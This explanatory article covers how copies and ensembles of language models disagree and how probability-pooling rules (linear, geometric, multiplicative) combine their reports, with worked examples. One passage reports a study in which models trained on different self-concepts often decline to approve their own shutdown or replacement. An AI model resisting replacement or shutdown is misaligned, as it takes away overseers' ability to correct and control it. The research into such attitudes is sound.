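# How copies, ensembles and merged AI models should reconcile conflicting beliefs

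## What does it mean for copies of an AI to disagree?

A large language model is a file of numbers that can be run as many times as the hardware allows. The copies start out identical but soon diverge, because they receive different text and generate their output partly at random, so two of them can later give opposite answers to the same question. A similar problem arises when someone asks several different models the same question, or blends the numbers of two models into a third. In each case, someone has to reconcile conflicting beliefs into one answer. The methods for doing this come from statistics, voting theory and machine learning.

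OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a large example. In September 2026, the company set AI agents (here, language models that can also run code and read a stored copy of the internet) to work on whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, so some agents looked for reasons why fluids always stay smooth while others looked for a way to make one reach infinite speed. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it.

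Suppose two of these agents had reached opposite conclusions about a step, such as whether a particular vortex keeps its energy finite. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, could settle the question, because it either passes the checker or fails. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that humans then need only confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. But Lean can check only finished proofs. Halfway through the run there were none, and the two agents would have had only more or less well-founded hunches about which idea was worth pursuing. Outside mathematics there is usually no checker, so nothing certifies in advance that a patient has kidney disease or that an experiment will come out positive.

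### The basic terms

A model is a trained network, identified by one fixed set of weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Any change to the weights produces a different model. An instance, or copy, is one run of a model with its own text in its context window. The context window holds everything the run can currently read: instructions, documents, messages from other agents and its own earlier reasoning. An ensemble is a set of models, or of samples from one model, whose outputs are combined while the models stay separate.

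A credence is the probability that a model or instance gives to a claim. Copies disagree when they give the same claim different credences. Their verdicts on whether the claim is true are a poor guide to how much they disagree. Copies at 0.55 and 0.99 disagree much more than copies at 0.51 and 0.49, even though only the second pair would give opposite verdicts.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Suppose an instance gives each of 100 claims a probability of 0.8. If 80 turn out true, the instance is calibrated at that level. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and anyone who bets on those claims at its odds will lose money. Calibration is a property of a long run of claims, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

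Calibration is also easy to achieve. Suppose that exactly half of another 100 claims are true. A copy that answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. A second copy gives 0.8 to fifty of the claims, of which forty are true, and 0.2 to the other fifty, of which ten are true. This copy is also calibrated, and its answers are far more informative.

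To tell the two copies apart, we have to score their forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true credence. The usual example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), where lower is better. The copy that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and the more informative one averages 0.16. A forecaster whose true credence is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9, and 0.30 if it reports 1. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the best report would be 1, and training a model on that penalty would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

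A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, whether or not it is accurate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models for coherence with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, a bettor who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative will pay 1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays out 1, and so will lose 0.10. The researchers asked models for probabilities of related future events, sometimes in one chat and sometimes in separate chats. Separate chats are the stronger test because they check whether answers given independently are coherent together, while a single chat only checks answers within one context.

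Each chat is a separate instance, so incoherence across chats is a disagreement among copies. If one copy gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and another gives its negation 0.5, neither has contradicted itself. But if each copy buys a bet that pays $1 if it wins, at a price equal to its probability, whoever funds both bets spends $1.10 and gets back only $1.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

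Describing models as having credences assumes that they have beliefs, or at least behave as if they do. People routinely explain the behaviour of humans and animals by their beliefs and desires, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that the behaviour of language models could be explained the same way if they had such states. According to interpretationism, a philosophical view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, predicts its behaviour well enough. It doesn't also need consciousness or any particular inner machinery.

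Sceptics doubt that there is anything stable to interpret. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks an object and answers yes or no while a user guesses. The model fails if it contradicts an earlier answer, but also if it switches objects partway through, which the user can't detect when every answer still fits the earlier ones. Consistent answers alone therefore don't establish that the model held one belief throughout.

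*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the interpretationist criterion into a measurement. The idea is that a real degree of belief should govern many different behaviours at once. For example, a copy that believes to degree 0.25 that a patient has chronic kidney disease should answer about 0.25 when asked outright. It should recommend a test if told to test anyone whose risk is at least 20%, but not if the threshold is 33.3%. It should accept a bet on the disease that wins four points or loses one, but decline a bet that wins two or loses one.

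So they collected 16 outputs on each of 500 cases: one numerical probability, two answers on five-step scales and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. The decisions included thresholds, bets and error costs that should lead to the same choice despite the different wording. They did this in three domains: kidney disease, with real patient profiles; Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf; and social-science experiments, where the model forecast which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

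The statistical machinery is simple. Each case gets one hidden number z between 0 and 1. The stated probability scatters around z. For each decision j, the log-odds that the model acts are

a_j + b_j × log(z / (1 − z)), with b_j greater than 0.

The model becomes more willing to act as z rises, and each decision has its own tipping point and steepness. The curves are restricted to rising ones because, with flexible enough curves, a single real number can encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder took this condition from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), along with the requirement that a belief contain all the information about the outcome that the decisions use. They fitted the curves on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the probability answers to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the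 decisions to predict the probability answers.

The predictions were accurate for the most capable models. The concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (0.5 is chance), was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90% of the variance in the outputs. For weak models, the predictions were much worse on both measures. Allowing a second hidden number made no detectable difference, which is some reason to think that a single degree of belief is the right description and not just a convenient one.

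A more relevant result for combining the beliefs of several copies is that, for the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the outputs together. Asking these models what they believe is therefore mostly enough. It isn't enough with weaker models, whose stated probabilities summarised their behaviour badly and who often required a higher probability before acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. Yamin and colleagues found a similar pattern in clinical diagnosis tasks, where stated beliefs contained less information than the models' decisions, but only slightly less for the strongest models.

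Smolin and Wilder write that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that a language model believes anything, because prediction does not settle what a belief is. Their tests also cover only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. But the predictive sense of belief seems to be enough for reconciling copies, because a number that predicts how a copy will act is worth combining with other such numbers, whether or not philosophers would call it a belief.

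### Is the believer the model or the instance?

If a model's beliefs were stored entirely in its weights, copies looking at the same case would differ only by noise in how they put a number on it. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases. They then started five copies from the end of each piece and asked every copy for a probability, which made 750 answers per model and domain. About half the variance in the answers to a given case lay between the pieces of reasoning, and copies that continued from the same text tended to agree more than copies that continued from different texts. The other half arose after the copies split from their shared text.

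If half the variance in copies' answers comes from their reasoning and half arises after it, averaging five answers that all continue the same reasoning reduces the variance only to 60% of a single answer's (0.5 + 0.5/5). Averaging answers from five copies that each reasoned from scratch reduces it to 20%. Neither average removes an error that all the copies share.

In a further test, they tried to predict one copy's outputs from those of a copy that had reasoned differently about the same case. This typically worked to some extent, but outputs from a copy with the same reasoning were generally better predictors, sometimes by a lot. The belief seems to belong partly to the model and partly to the instance. The even split comes from two models much weaker than the strongest ones, and frontier models could show a different split.

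Philosophers disagree about which part of an AI system holds its beliefs. The weights are an odd candidate, because they don't change during a conversation and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the believer to the memory thread of a conversation, so it survives even if the provider switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, object that the new model has to reread the transcript and build its internal states from scratch with its own weights, so anything the old model had planned but not written down is lost. They think the instance is a better candidate.

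Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously. A persona is a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt in many conversations and drop partway through one. They cite evidence that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true or false depends on the persona it has adopted. If that holds generally, two copies with the same weights and the same facts could disagree simply because their conversations had drawn out different personas.

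Training can also change what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained separate versions of five open-weight models, each on one of five ideas of what "I" refers to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training text for each idea was 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" meant and expressed no wishes or values. The researchers then told each version that another deployment had the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether each version would approve its own shutdown if a substitute took over its work.

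| What "I" refers to | An identical copy "is me" | Approves replacement by an identical copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The 39% for the model family is a little misleading, since the versions that answered no typically explained that both deployments were parts of one self. All of these results come from forced choices in imagined scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also asked about identity and survival but not about facts, so the results don't show whether a model that regards a copy as itself would give more weight to the copy's credences. Regarding the copy as itself would be a bad reason to do so, because a copy's report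 is useful to another copy to the extent that it draws on evidence or reasoning the other lacks.

### Why copies and models come to disagree

Conflicting credences have three main causes: random variation in reasoning, different evidence and different training. The Navier–Stokes run had room for all of them.

Random variation can make copies disagree even when they start out identical. A language model normally writes by drawing each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so two copies with the same weights and the same prompt soon produce different text, and an early choice of approach affects everything that follows. The branching experiment measured this. Neither copy has information about the world that the other lacks.

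Different evidence is the legitimate reason for copies to disagree. An agent that has found a counterexample ought to disagree with one that hasn't. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the contents of a model's context window can change its stated beliefs, by asking the same questions before and after a debate or a long stretch of reading. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion of moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political questions after it read texts from the opposing side. Both are 2025 models, and newer ones may shift less.

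However, things other than evidence can change a copy's beliefs. Geng and colleagues recorded a shift of 72.7% when a second model tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, and 65.7% when it appealed to empathy. Two copies with different histories may therefore disagree because one has learned something, or because one has talked with a more persuasive partner.

Models can also disagree because they were trained differently and so have different weights. Of the causes of disagreement, this one most resembles a difference of outlook between people. Geng and colleagues built some of their debates from safety requests that one developer's model granted and another's refused. The difference in training can be much smaller. OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so early and late conclusions may have come from different weights. Giving both models all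 the same documents might not resolve such a disagreement, because they would still interpret the documents differently.

The causes also overlap. Once a copy has written out a line of reasoning that began with a random choice, that reasoning stays in the context window and influences the copy much as a document would. A second copy that receives the text in a message may mistake it for a finding.

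Rerunning the copies helps to separate the causes of a disagreement. Suppose one agent gives a lemma a 0.9 probability of being true and another gives it 0.4. We can rerun each agent several times from its original documents, without its earlier reasoning. If both sets of answers spread over the same range, the gap was due to chance. If the gap persists, we can swap the documents and run the agents again. The gap comes from what the agents had read if the higher probability follows the documents, and from training if it stays with the same weights.

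The methods for turning such conflicts into one answer are these:

- Pooling: each copy or model reports a probability, and a formula combines the reports into one.
- Voting: each copy or model names an answer, and the most common answer wins.
- Discussion: the copies or models read one another's arguments and may revise their answers.
- Sharing evidence: the copies exchange what they have read or found, and then judge all of it together.
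- Weight merging: an engineer averages or otherwise combines the weights of several models into one new model, which does nothing for copies, since their weights are already the same.

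## How can several probabilities be combined into one?

Suppose two agents working on the same proof disagree about a lemma. One gives it a 0.3 probability of being true and the other 0.8, and the program that coordinates them needs a single number to decide whether to assign more agents to it. The quickest way to get one is to apply a formula called a pooling rule. Three of these rules get most of the attention, and they give different answers even in this small case.

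### The three formulas

The linear pool is the average of the probabilities, so it puts the lemma at (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55.

The multiplicative and geometric pools are easiest to work out in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability of being true divided by its probability of being false, so a probability of 0.3 is odds of 3/7 and 0.8 is odds of 4. Odds of o convert back into a probability of o / (1 + o). The multiplicative pool multiplies the odds, giving 3/7 × 4 = 1.71, or a probability of 0.63. The geometric pool takes the square root of that product, giving 1.31, or a probability of 0.57. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so on the log-odds scale the multiplicative pool is the sum of the two reports and the geometric pool is their average.

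In terms of the reported probabilities p and q, the formulas are:

- linear: (p + q) / 2
- geometric: √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))
- multiplicative: pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

When a question has more than two possible answers, the geometric and multiplicative pools apply the same operation to each answer's probabilities, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The linear and geometric pools can give some reporters more weight than others, as long as the weights add up to 1.

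Reports of 0.3 and 0.8 make the rules look more alike than they are. Other pairs separate them:

| Reports | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 and 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

When the reports agree, the multiplicative pool gives a more extreme probability than either of them, while the linear and geometric pools return the shared value. A report of 0.5 has no effect on the multiplicative pool but moves the linear pool much closer to 0.5. A report of exactly 0 forces the geometric and multiplicative pools to 0, so one overconfident copy could overrule a thousand others. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, note that statisticians usually consider this a major defect of the geometric pool. They think it can be an advantage if reporters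 give 0 only to what their evidence has excluded.

Engineers who combine neural networks also use these rules, sometimes without naming them. Averaging the networks' output probabilities is linear pooling. Averaging their logits, the scores a classifier computes for each possible answer, is geometric pooling, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world*. To get probabilities, a classifier exponentiates its logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. Exponentiating turns sums into products, so averaging two networks' logits gives each answer a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities.

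Averaging probabilities and averaging logits can favor different answers. Suppose one network gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.02, 0.30 and 0.68. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.29 and 0.35, so the first diagnosis narrowly wins. Averaging the logits gives the second diagnosis 0.55. It wins even though neither network ranked it first, because each of the other two got only 0.02 from one of the networks.

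### What should a pooling rule preserve?

One way to choose among the rules is to list the requirements, called axioms, that a good rule should meet and see which formulas meet them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) surveys the results of this approach.

Event-wise independence requires the pooled probability of a claim to depend only on the probabilities the reporters gave that claim. It lets a group settle a complicated matter one question at a time. It also stops anyone from changing the group's view of one claim by adding other claims for the group to consider.

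The linear pool satisfies this axiom and the geometric pool doesn't. Suppose the two agents are choosing among three explanations for a bug, and give the first explanation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. If the question is only whether the first explanation is right, the geometric pool gives it 0.57. Now suppose the question lists all three explanations. The first agent splits its remaining 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.1, and the second splits its remaining 0.2 into 0.02 and 0.18. The geometric pool now gives the first explanation 0.67. Neither agent has changed its probability for that explanation, but they disagree about the other two, and the geometric pool lowers the combined probability of those two as a result.

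A pooling rule preserves unanimity if it gives the group the same credences as the reporters whenever they all agree. Both averages do this, but the multiplicative pool does not, since it turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.94.

When there are at least three possibilities, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both axioms, a result from the early 1980s. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims have to add up, both in each report and in the pooled answer. If each claim's pooled probability depends only on the probabilities reported for that claim, the pooling function must preserve sums. Among functions that stay between 0 and 1, only weighted sums do this, and unanimity then forces the weights to add up to 1. The weights also can't vary with the claim. A single linear pool can't give a chemist more weight on chemistry and an economist more weight on prices, because the resulting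 probabilities might not add up.

The third axiom, external Bayesianity, requires that when everyone receives the same new evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as pooling before updating. Without it, someone who controls when evidence comes out can influence the group's conclusion.

Suppose both agents see the result of a computer search that is four times as likely if the lemma is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each agent's odds go up by a factor of 4, which takes 0.3 to 0.63 and 0.8 to 0.94. The linear pool of the new reports is 0.79. If the coordinator instead pools the old reports to get 0.55 and then multiplies those odds by 4, the answer is 0.83. The geometric pool gives 0.84 in either order. The last column of this table adds a variation, in which only one of the agents sees the search result before they pool:

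| Rule | Both update, then pool | Pool, then update | One updates, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.72 or 0.62, depending on which agent |
| Geometric | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Multiplicative | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The multiplicative pool fails external Bayesianity because it counts the search result twice, raising the odds by a factor of 16 instead of 4. But when only one agent has seen the result, the multiplicative pool gives it exactly the right force, and the geometric pool gives it too little, raising the odds by a factor of only 2. Dietrich and List call this second property individualwise Bayesianity: it should make no difference whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools have it. (Their multiplicative pools include versions with an adjustment for what the members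 believed at the outset.)

Dietrich (2016) proves in *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups* that no formula can pass both tests. Suppose both agents' odds have gone up by a factor of 4. If they saw the same search result, the group's odds should also go up by a factor of 4. If they saw the results of two unrelated searches, the group's odds should go up by a factor of 16. But the agents report the same new probabilities in both cases, and a pooling rule uses only those probabilities, so it must give the same answer in both. The problem is milder for evidence that only eliminates some of the possibilities under discussion, which any geometric rule with positive weights can handle. Averaging probabilities fails every version of the test in Dietrich's paper.

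The requirement that a pool keep any probability its members all share also looks less compelling once their evidence is considered. If each member of a climate panel has raised an event's probability from a much lower starting point to 0.9 after seeing different private data from the others, the panel has more evidence than any one member, and its probability should be above 0.9. If they have all read the same data, 0.9 is right. Dietrich and List therefore recommend the geometric pool for shared information and the multiplicative pool for private information. They defend the linear pool only as a fair way to represent everyone's views, not as a way of getting at the truth.

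Linear pooling can also make independent claims look related. Suppose one agent thinks that two lemmas each have a 0.2 chance of being true, independently of each other, while a second agent gives each of them 0.8, also independently. The linear pool gives each lemma 0.5, but it gives both together the average of 0.04 and 0.64, which is 0.34 rather than the 0.25 that independence requires. In *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025), Pettigrew and Weisberg combine this defect with the earlier theorem to show that no rule has event-wise independence, preserves unanimity and preserves independence between claims, unless it copies one agent and ignores the rest. Dietrich and List doubt that failing to preserve independence between claims matters much, because two claims can look independent by accident, and they see little reason to preserve that.

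A group could also give a range instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss rules for doing this in *Opinion Pooling*. For the lemma, the range might be 0.3 to 0.8. This avoids some of the conflicts between axioms, but the coordinator still has to decide whether to assign more agents, and a range may not be enough for that.

### Treating the reports as data

A Bayesian might object to looking for a formula and instead treat the agents' reports as evidence, using Bayes' rule to update on them. This approach is called supra-Bayesian pooling. An agent's report of 0.8 is evidence that the lemma is true to the extent that the agent reports 0.8 more often for true lemmas than for false ones.

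Suppose the coordinator has records of 1,000 lemmas that turned out true and 1,000 that turned out false. The first agent reported roughly 0.3 and the second roughly 0.8 for 60 of the true lemmas and 20 of the false ones. That pair of reports is three times as likely for a true lemma as for a false one, so a coordinator that started with a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.75. The same reports from a different pair of agents could justify a different answer. If the second agent were systematically wrong, its 0.8 would be a reason to lower the probability.

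The method is hard to apply because the coordinator needs a probability for every possible combination of reports, given each possible truth. Ten agents with ten levels of confidence each can produce ten billion combinations, so in practice someone has to assume a simple model of how the reports relate to one another. Dietrich raises the more philosophical objection that the method produces an outside observer's beliefs, not the group's. That matters for a committee that wants to know what it collectively thinks, but it seems less serious for AI agents when a program actually collects their reports and acts on the result.

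If supra-Bayesian pooling is the ideal, a simple formula could still approximate it well. Baccelli and Stewart looked for cases where a formula matches it exactly. In their main setting, everyone starts with the same credences, learns something that excludes some possibilities, and then announces a full set of new probabilities. The geometric pool then gives the supra-Bayesian answer, but a linear pool that gives everyone some weight can't, except in trivial cases.

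Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, compare linear and geometric pooling using two coin tosses. Two people initially give a probability of 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Together, their observations show that the sequence was heads then tails. The geometric pool gives that sequence a probability of 1, because at least one person now gives each alternative a probability of 0. The linear pool gives it only 1/3, and gives 1/3 each to two heads and two tails, which the combined evidence rules out.

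However, they don't think this is much of an argument for the geometric pool. Some quite different rules also give the right answer in the example. Anyone who hears another person's probability for every sequence can also tell from the zeros what that person saw, though it would be simpler to ask what they saw. The example also has little bearing on reports such as 0.3 and 0.8, which don't rule out any outcome.

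### Matching the rule to how the reports arose

Tammet and colleagues choose a rule for combining probabilities by first specifying what the numbers mean and how they came about, then working out what probability follows. In their approach, each rule is correct only in some situations.

Averaging is correct when the reports describe rival cases of which only one applies. Suppose someone asks about Cambridge without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a probability of 0.3 on the first reading and 0.8 on the second, and the readings are equally likely, the probability that it is true is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the first reading instead has a probability of 0.7, the result is 0.45. This follows from the laws of probability, so Dietrich and List's verdict on the linear pool needs a qualification. The linear pool can give exactly the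 right probability that a claim is true, but only when the reports answer different versions of the question rather than the same one.

Multiplying the odds is correct when the reporters are calibrated, share a starting credence of 0.5, and have seen independent evidence about the same case. For example, one model might see an image and another the accompanying text. The evidence must be independent given the truth, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning what is in the image doesn't help us predict what is in the text. If both models report 0.8, the combined probability should be about 0.94.

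The geometric pool is correct when two agents have independent evidence but both exaggerate it by doubling their log-odds, so that they report odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1. Averaging the log-odds removes the exaggeration because it halves each agent's log-odds and adds the halves. If the two agents who report 0.3 and 0.8 are overconfident in this way, they should have reported 0.40 and 0.67. Multiplying the odds for those probabilities gives a combined probability of 0.57, the same as the geometric pool of the original reports.

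The geometric pool is also correct when both reports repeat the same evidence. Two calibrated reporters who have seen the same evidence will report the same probability, and both the geometric and linear pools return it unchanged. This case is therefore an argument against multiplying, but it doesn't favour the geometric pool over the linear one. Copies that have read the same documents and still disagree because of chance variation in their reasoning are in neither of these idealised situations.

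Some pairs of probabilities shouldn't be combined with any of the three rules. If one program has a 0.3 chance of passing a test suite and another has a 0.8 chance, the chance that at least one passes is 0.86 when their failures are independent, but only 0.8 when the better program passes whenever the worse one does.

To see how much a mismatch costs, Tammet and colleagues simulated 100,000 rounds of each situation and applied all the rules to the same reports. They scored each rule by the growth of a bettor's money. In every round the bettor splits everything they have between the two outcomes in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. This amounts to a proper scoring rule, since the money grows fastest if the pooled probability is correct. The table gives the shortfall from the best possible growth, in bits per round, where losing one bit means ending up with half as much money:

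| How the reports arose | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

These small losses compound. With independent evidence, someone who averages the probabilities will have about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as someone who multiplies the odds. In the case with two readings, multiplying the odds does worse than ignoring both reports and answering 0.5, which falls short by only 0.060 bits. The geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three methods, which is some reason to use it when nobody knows how the reports arose, but a different selection of situations could change this result.

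A benchmark that only checks whether the pooled answer is on the right side of 0.5 would miss all of this. For two reports, the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools are all above 0.5 in exactly the same cases, namely when p + q is greater than 1. For the multiplicative pool, for instance, the answer is above 0.5 when pq is greater than (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q > 1. The three rules therefore have identical accuracy, however far apart their probabilities are. (With more reports they can come apart. For 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8, the linear pool is 0.55 and the geometric pool 0.49.)

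The differences matter when a decision has a different threshold. In a second set of simulations, each report gave the probability that an answer was faulty, and a system had to either release the answer or pay a human to review it. Review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of the damage it would prevent. If that ratio is 0.6 and the reports are 0.3 and 0.8, the system releases the answer under the linear and geometric pools but sends it for review under the multiplicative pool.

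With independent evidence and a fraction of 0.2, averaging the probabilities led to an avoidable cost of 0.182 per round. Multiplying the odds led to 0.165, the lowest that any forecast could achieve. At a fraction of 0.5, the rules tied to four decimal places.

Tammet and colleagues fixed in advance how the reports arose in each simulation, so these experiments show what follows from each situation but not how to tell which one applies. A coordinator of AI agents can learn some of this from logs of what each agent has read, and by rerunning agents with their documents swapped.

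### The case for multiplying

Pettigrew and Weisberg's main argument for the multiplicative pool in *Jeffrey Pooling* is about order. A reader might give a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election, then read a column by an equally well-informed writer who gives 80%. The linear pool moves the reader to 60% and the multiplicative pool to 73%. The reader then has to adjust their related opinions, such as how likely the candidate's party is to win a majority. The standard method, Jeffrey conditionalization, keeps the conditional probabilities of a majority given a win and given a loss fixed, and changes only how much weight each case gets.

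If the reader then comes across a second column, about a different candidate, linear pooling makes their final probabilities depend on which column they read first, which presumably shouldn't matter. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, the reader starts with probabilities of 0.3 that both candidates win, 0.1 that only the first does, 0.2 that only the second does and 0.4 that neither does. The second column gives the second candidate a probability of 0.6. With linear pooling, the reader ends up giving the second candidate 0.59 if they read the columns in this order and 0.63 if they read them in reverse. With multiplicative pooling, they end up at 0.72 either way, because each column multiplies the four starting probabilities by fixed factors (before rescaling) and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

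They prove that the multiplicative pool is the only rule that guarantees this, among rules that meet four conditions:

- If the other report is 0.5, a higher credence of one's own leads to a higher pooled credence.
- Two reports of 0.5 give 0.5.
- The pooled credence has no sudden jumps.
- Swapping the two reports makes no difference.

The paper acknowledges that the last condition limits the argument to equally competent and well-informed parties. The argument is also strongest when reports arrive one at a time, because a coordinator that waits for every report on a claim can average them all at once, and then the order doesn't matter.

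A second argument is that multiplying can recover evidence that nobody has shared. In *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who know nothing about a coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads. Each tosses it 20 times in private, and they get 5 and 15 heads. If they multiply their probabilities for each possible bias, they get the same result as if they had seen all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads. The geometric pool would match the result of seeing only 20 tosses with 10 heads, so it would be centered correctly but too spread out. The linear pool would have two peaks, one near each person's result, and little probability in the middle, where the combined evidence points. Multiplying works perfectly here only if the other person's starting credences are uniform, or are known so that the calculation can cancel them out.

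But the right method depends on what question the two people answer. Suppose each got 15 heads in 20 tosses and reports only their credence that the next toss will be heads, which is 0.73 for both. The correct answer given all 40 tosses is 0.74, but multiplying gives 0.88. Their tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but not given the result of the next toss, because all the tosses reflect the same bias. Averaging with a small correction gives the right answer here. The same mistake would be easy to make with agents that have each tested a program on separate inputs and then report the chance that it will handle the next one.

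The main objection to multiplying is that it counts shared evidence more than once. This is a particular risk with copies of one model, which have the same training and often the same documents. If ten copies read the same report and each assigns a claim a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, multiplying their odds gives about a million to one. The ten copies have no more evidence than one copy does, so the answer should still be 0.8. Pettigrew and Weisberg wouldn't recommend multiplying here. They say that different rules suit different circumstances, and their argument from evidence requires the two parties' evidence to be independent.

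A compromise is to multiply each report's log-odds by a discount a before adding them. For two reports, a = 1 gives the multiplicative pool and a = 1/2 gives the geometric pool, so a value in between might suit partly shared evidence. Tammet and colleagues tested this with reporters who each saw one shared observation and one private one. The best discount was 0.6, but the pool still fell short of the best possible growth by 0.044 bits per round. No fixed discount can always be right, because the right correction depends on what the shared observation was and whether the private ones agreed with it. The coordinator would need to know which evidence the reporters had in common, and two probabilities don't contain that information.

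## Does combining probabilities keep them calibrated?

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated, unless one of them gets all the weight. Statisticians have several ways to correct the average, but a correction that works when forecasters have different evidence makes the average worse when they share a mistake.

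### Why averages are underconfident

Suppose two agents check claims, half of which are true. Each agent sees its own piece of evidence, and the two pieces are independent given the truth. An agent reports 0.7 if its evidence favours the claim and 0.3 if it doesn't. Both agents are calibrated, so 70% of the claims that either one puts at 0.7 are true. Over 1,000 claims, their reports combine like this:

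| Reports | Claims | True claims | Share true | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.7 | 290 | 245 | 84% | 0.7 |
| One 0.7, one 0.3 | 420 | 210 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both 0.3 | 290 | 45 | 16% | 0.3 |

When both agents report 0.7, the average is 0.7, but 84% of those claims are true. The average is too low because each report is based on one piece of evidence, while the two together are based on two. The geometric pool also returns 0.7. The multiplicative pool gives 0.84, 0.5 and 0.16, which matches the share of claims that are true in every row.

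The theorem doesn't depend on the evidence being independent. Suppose the second agent has no information except that half of all claims are true, so it always reports 0.5 and is calibrated. When the first agent reports 0.9, the average is 0.7, although 90% of such claims are true.

A short calculation shows why this happens in general. Call the two reports p and q, give them weights w and 1 − w, and let the pool be r = wp + (1 − w)q. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If p is calibrated, the average of Y × p over many claims equals the average of p², because a fraction p of the claims with report p have Y = 1. The same goes for q. The average of Y × r is therefore the average of wp² + (1 − w)q². If r were calibrated, this would have to equal the average of r². But

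wp² + (1 − w)q² − r² = w(1 − w)(p − q)²,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever the reports differ. So r can be calibrated only if p and q always agree or one of them has no weight.

The sign of the gap also shows the direction of the error. The share of true claims rises more steeply than the average report, so high averages tend to be too low and low averages too high. The error grows as the reports differ more from claim to claim. In the example, the share of true claims moves 1.72 times as far from 0.5 as the average report does.

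An underconfident average can still score better than the individual reports, because the other gains from averaging can outweigh the loss of calibration. In the example, each agent has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), the average of their reports scores 0.193, and the multiplicative pool scores 0.181.

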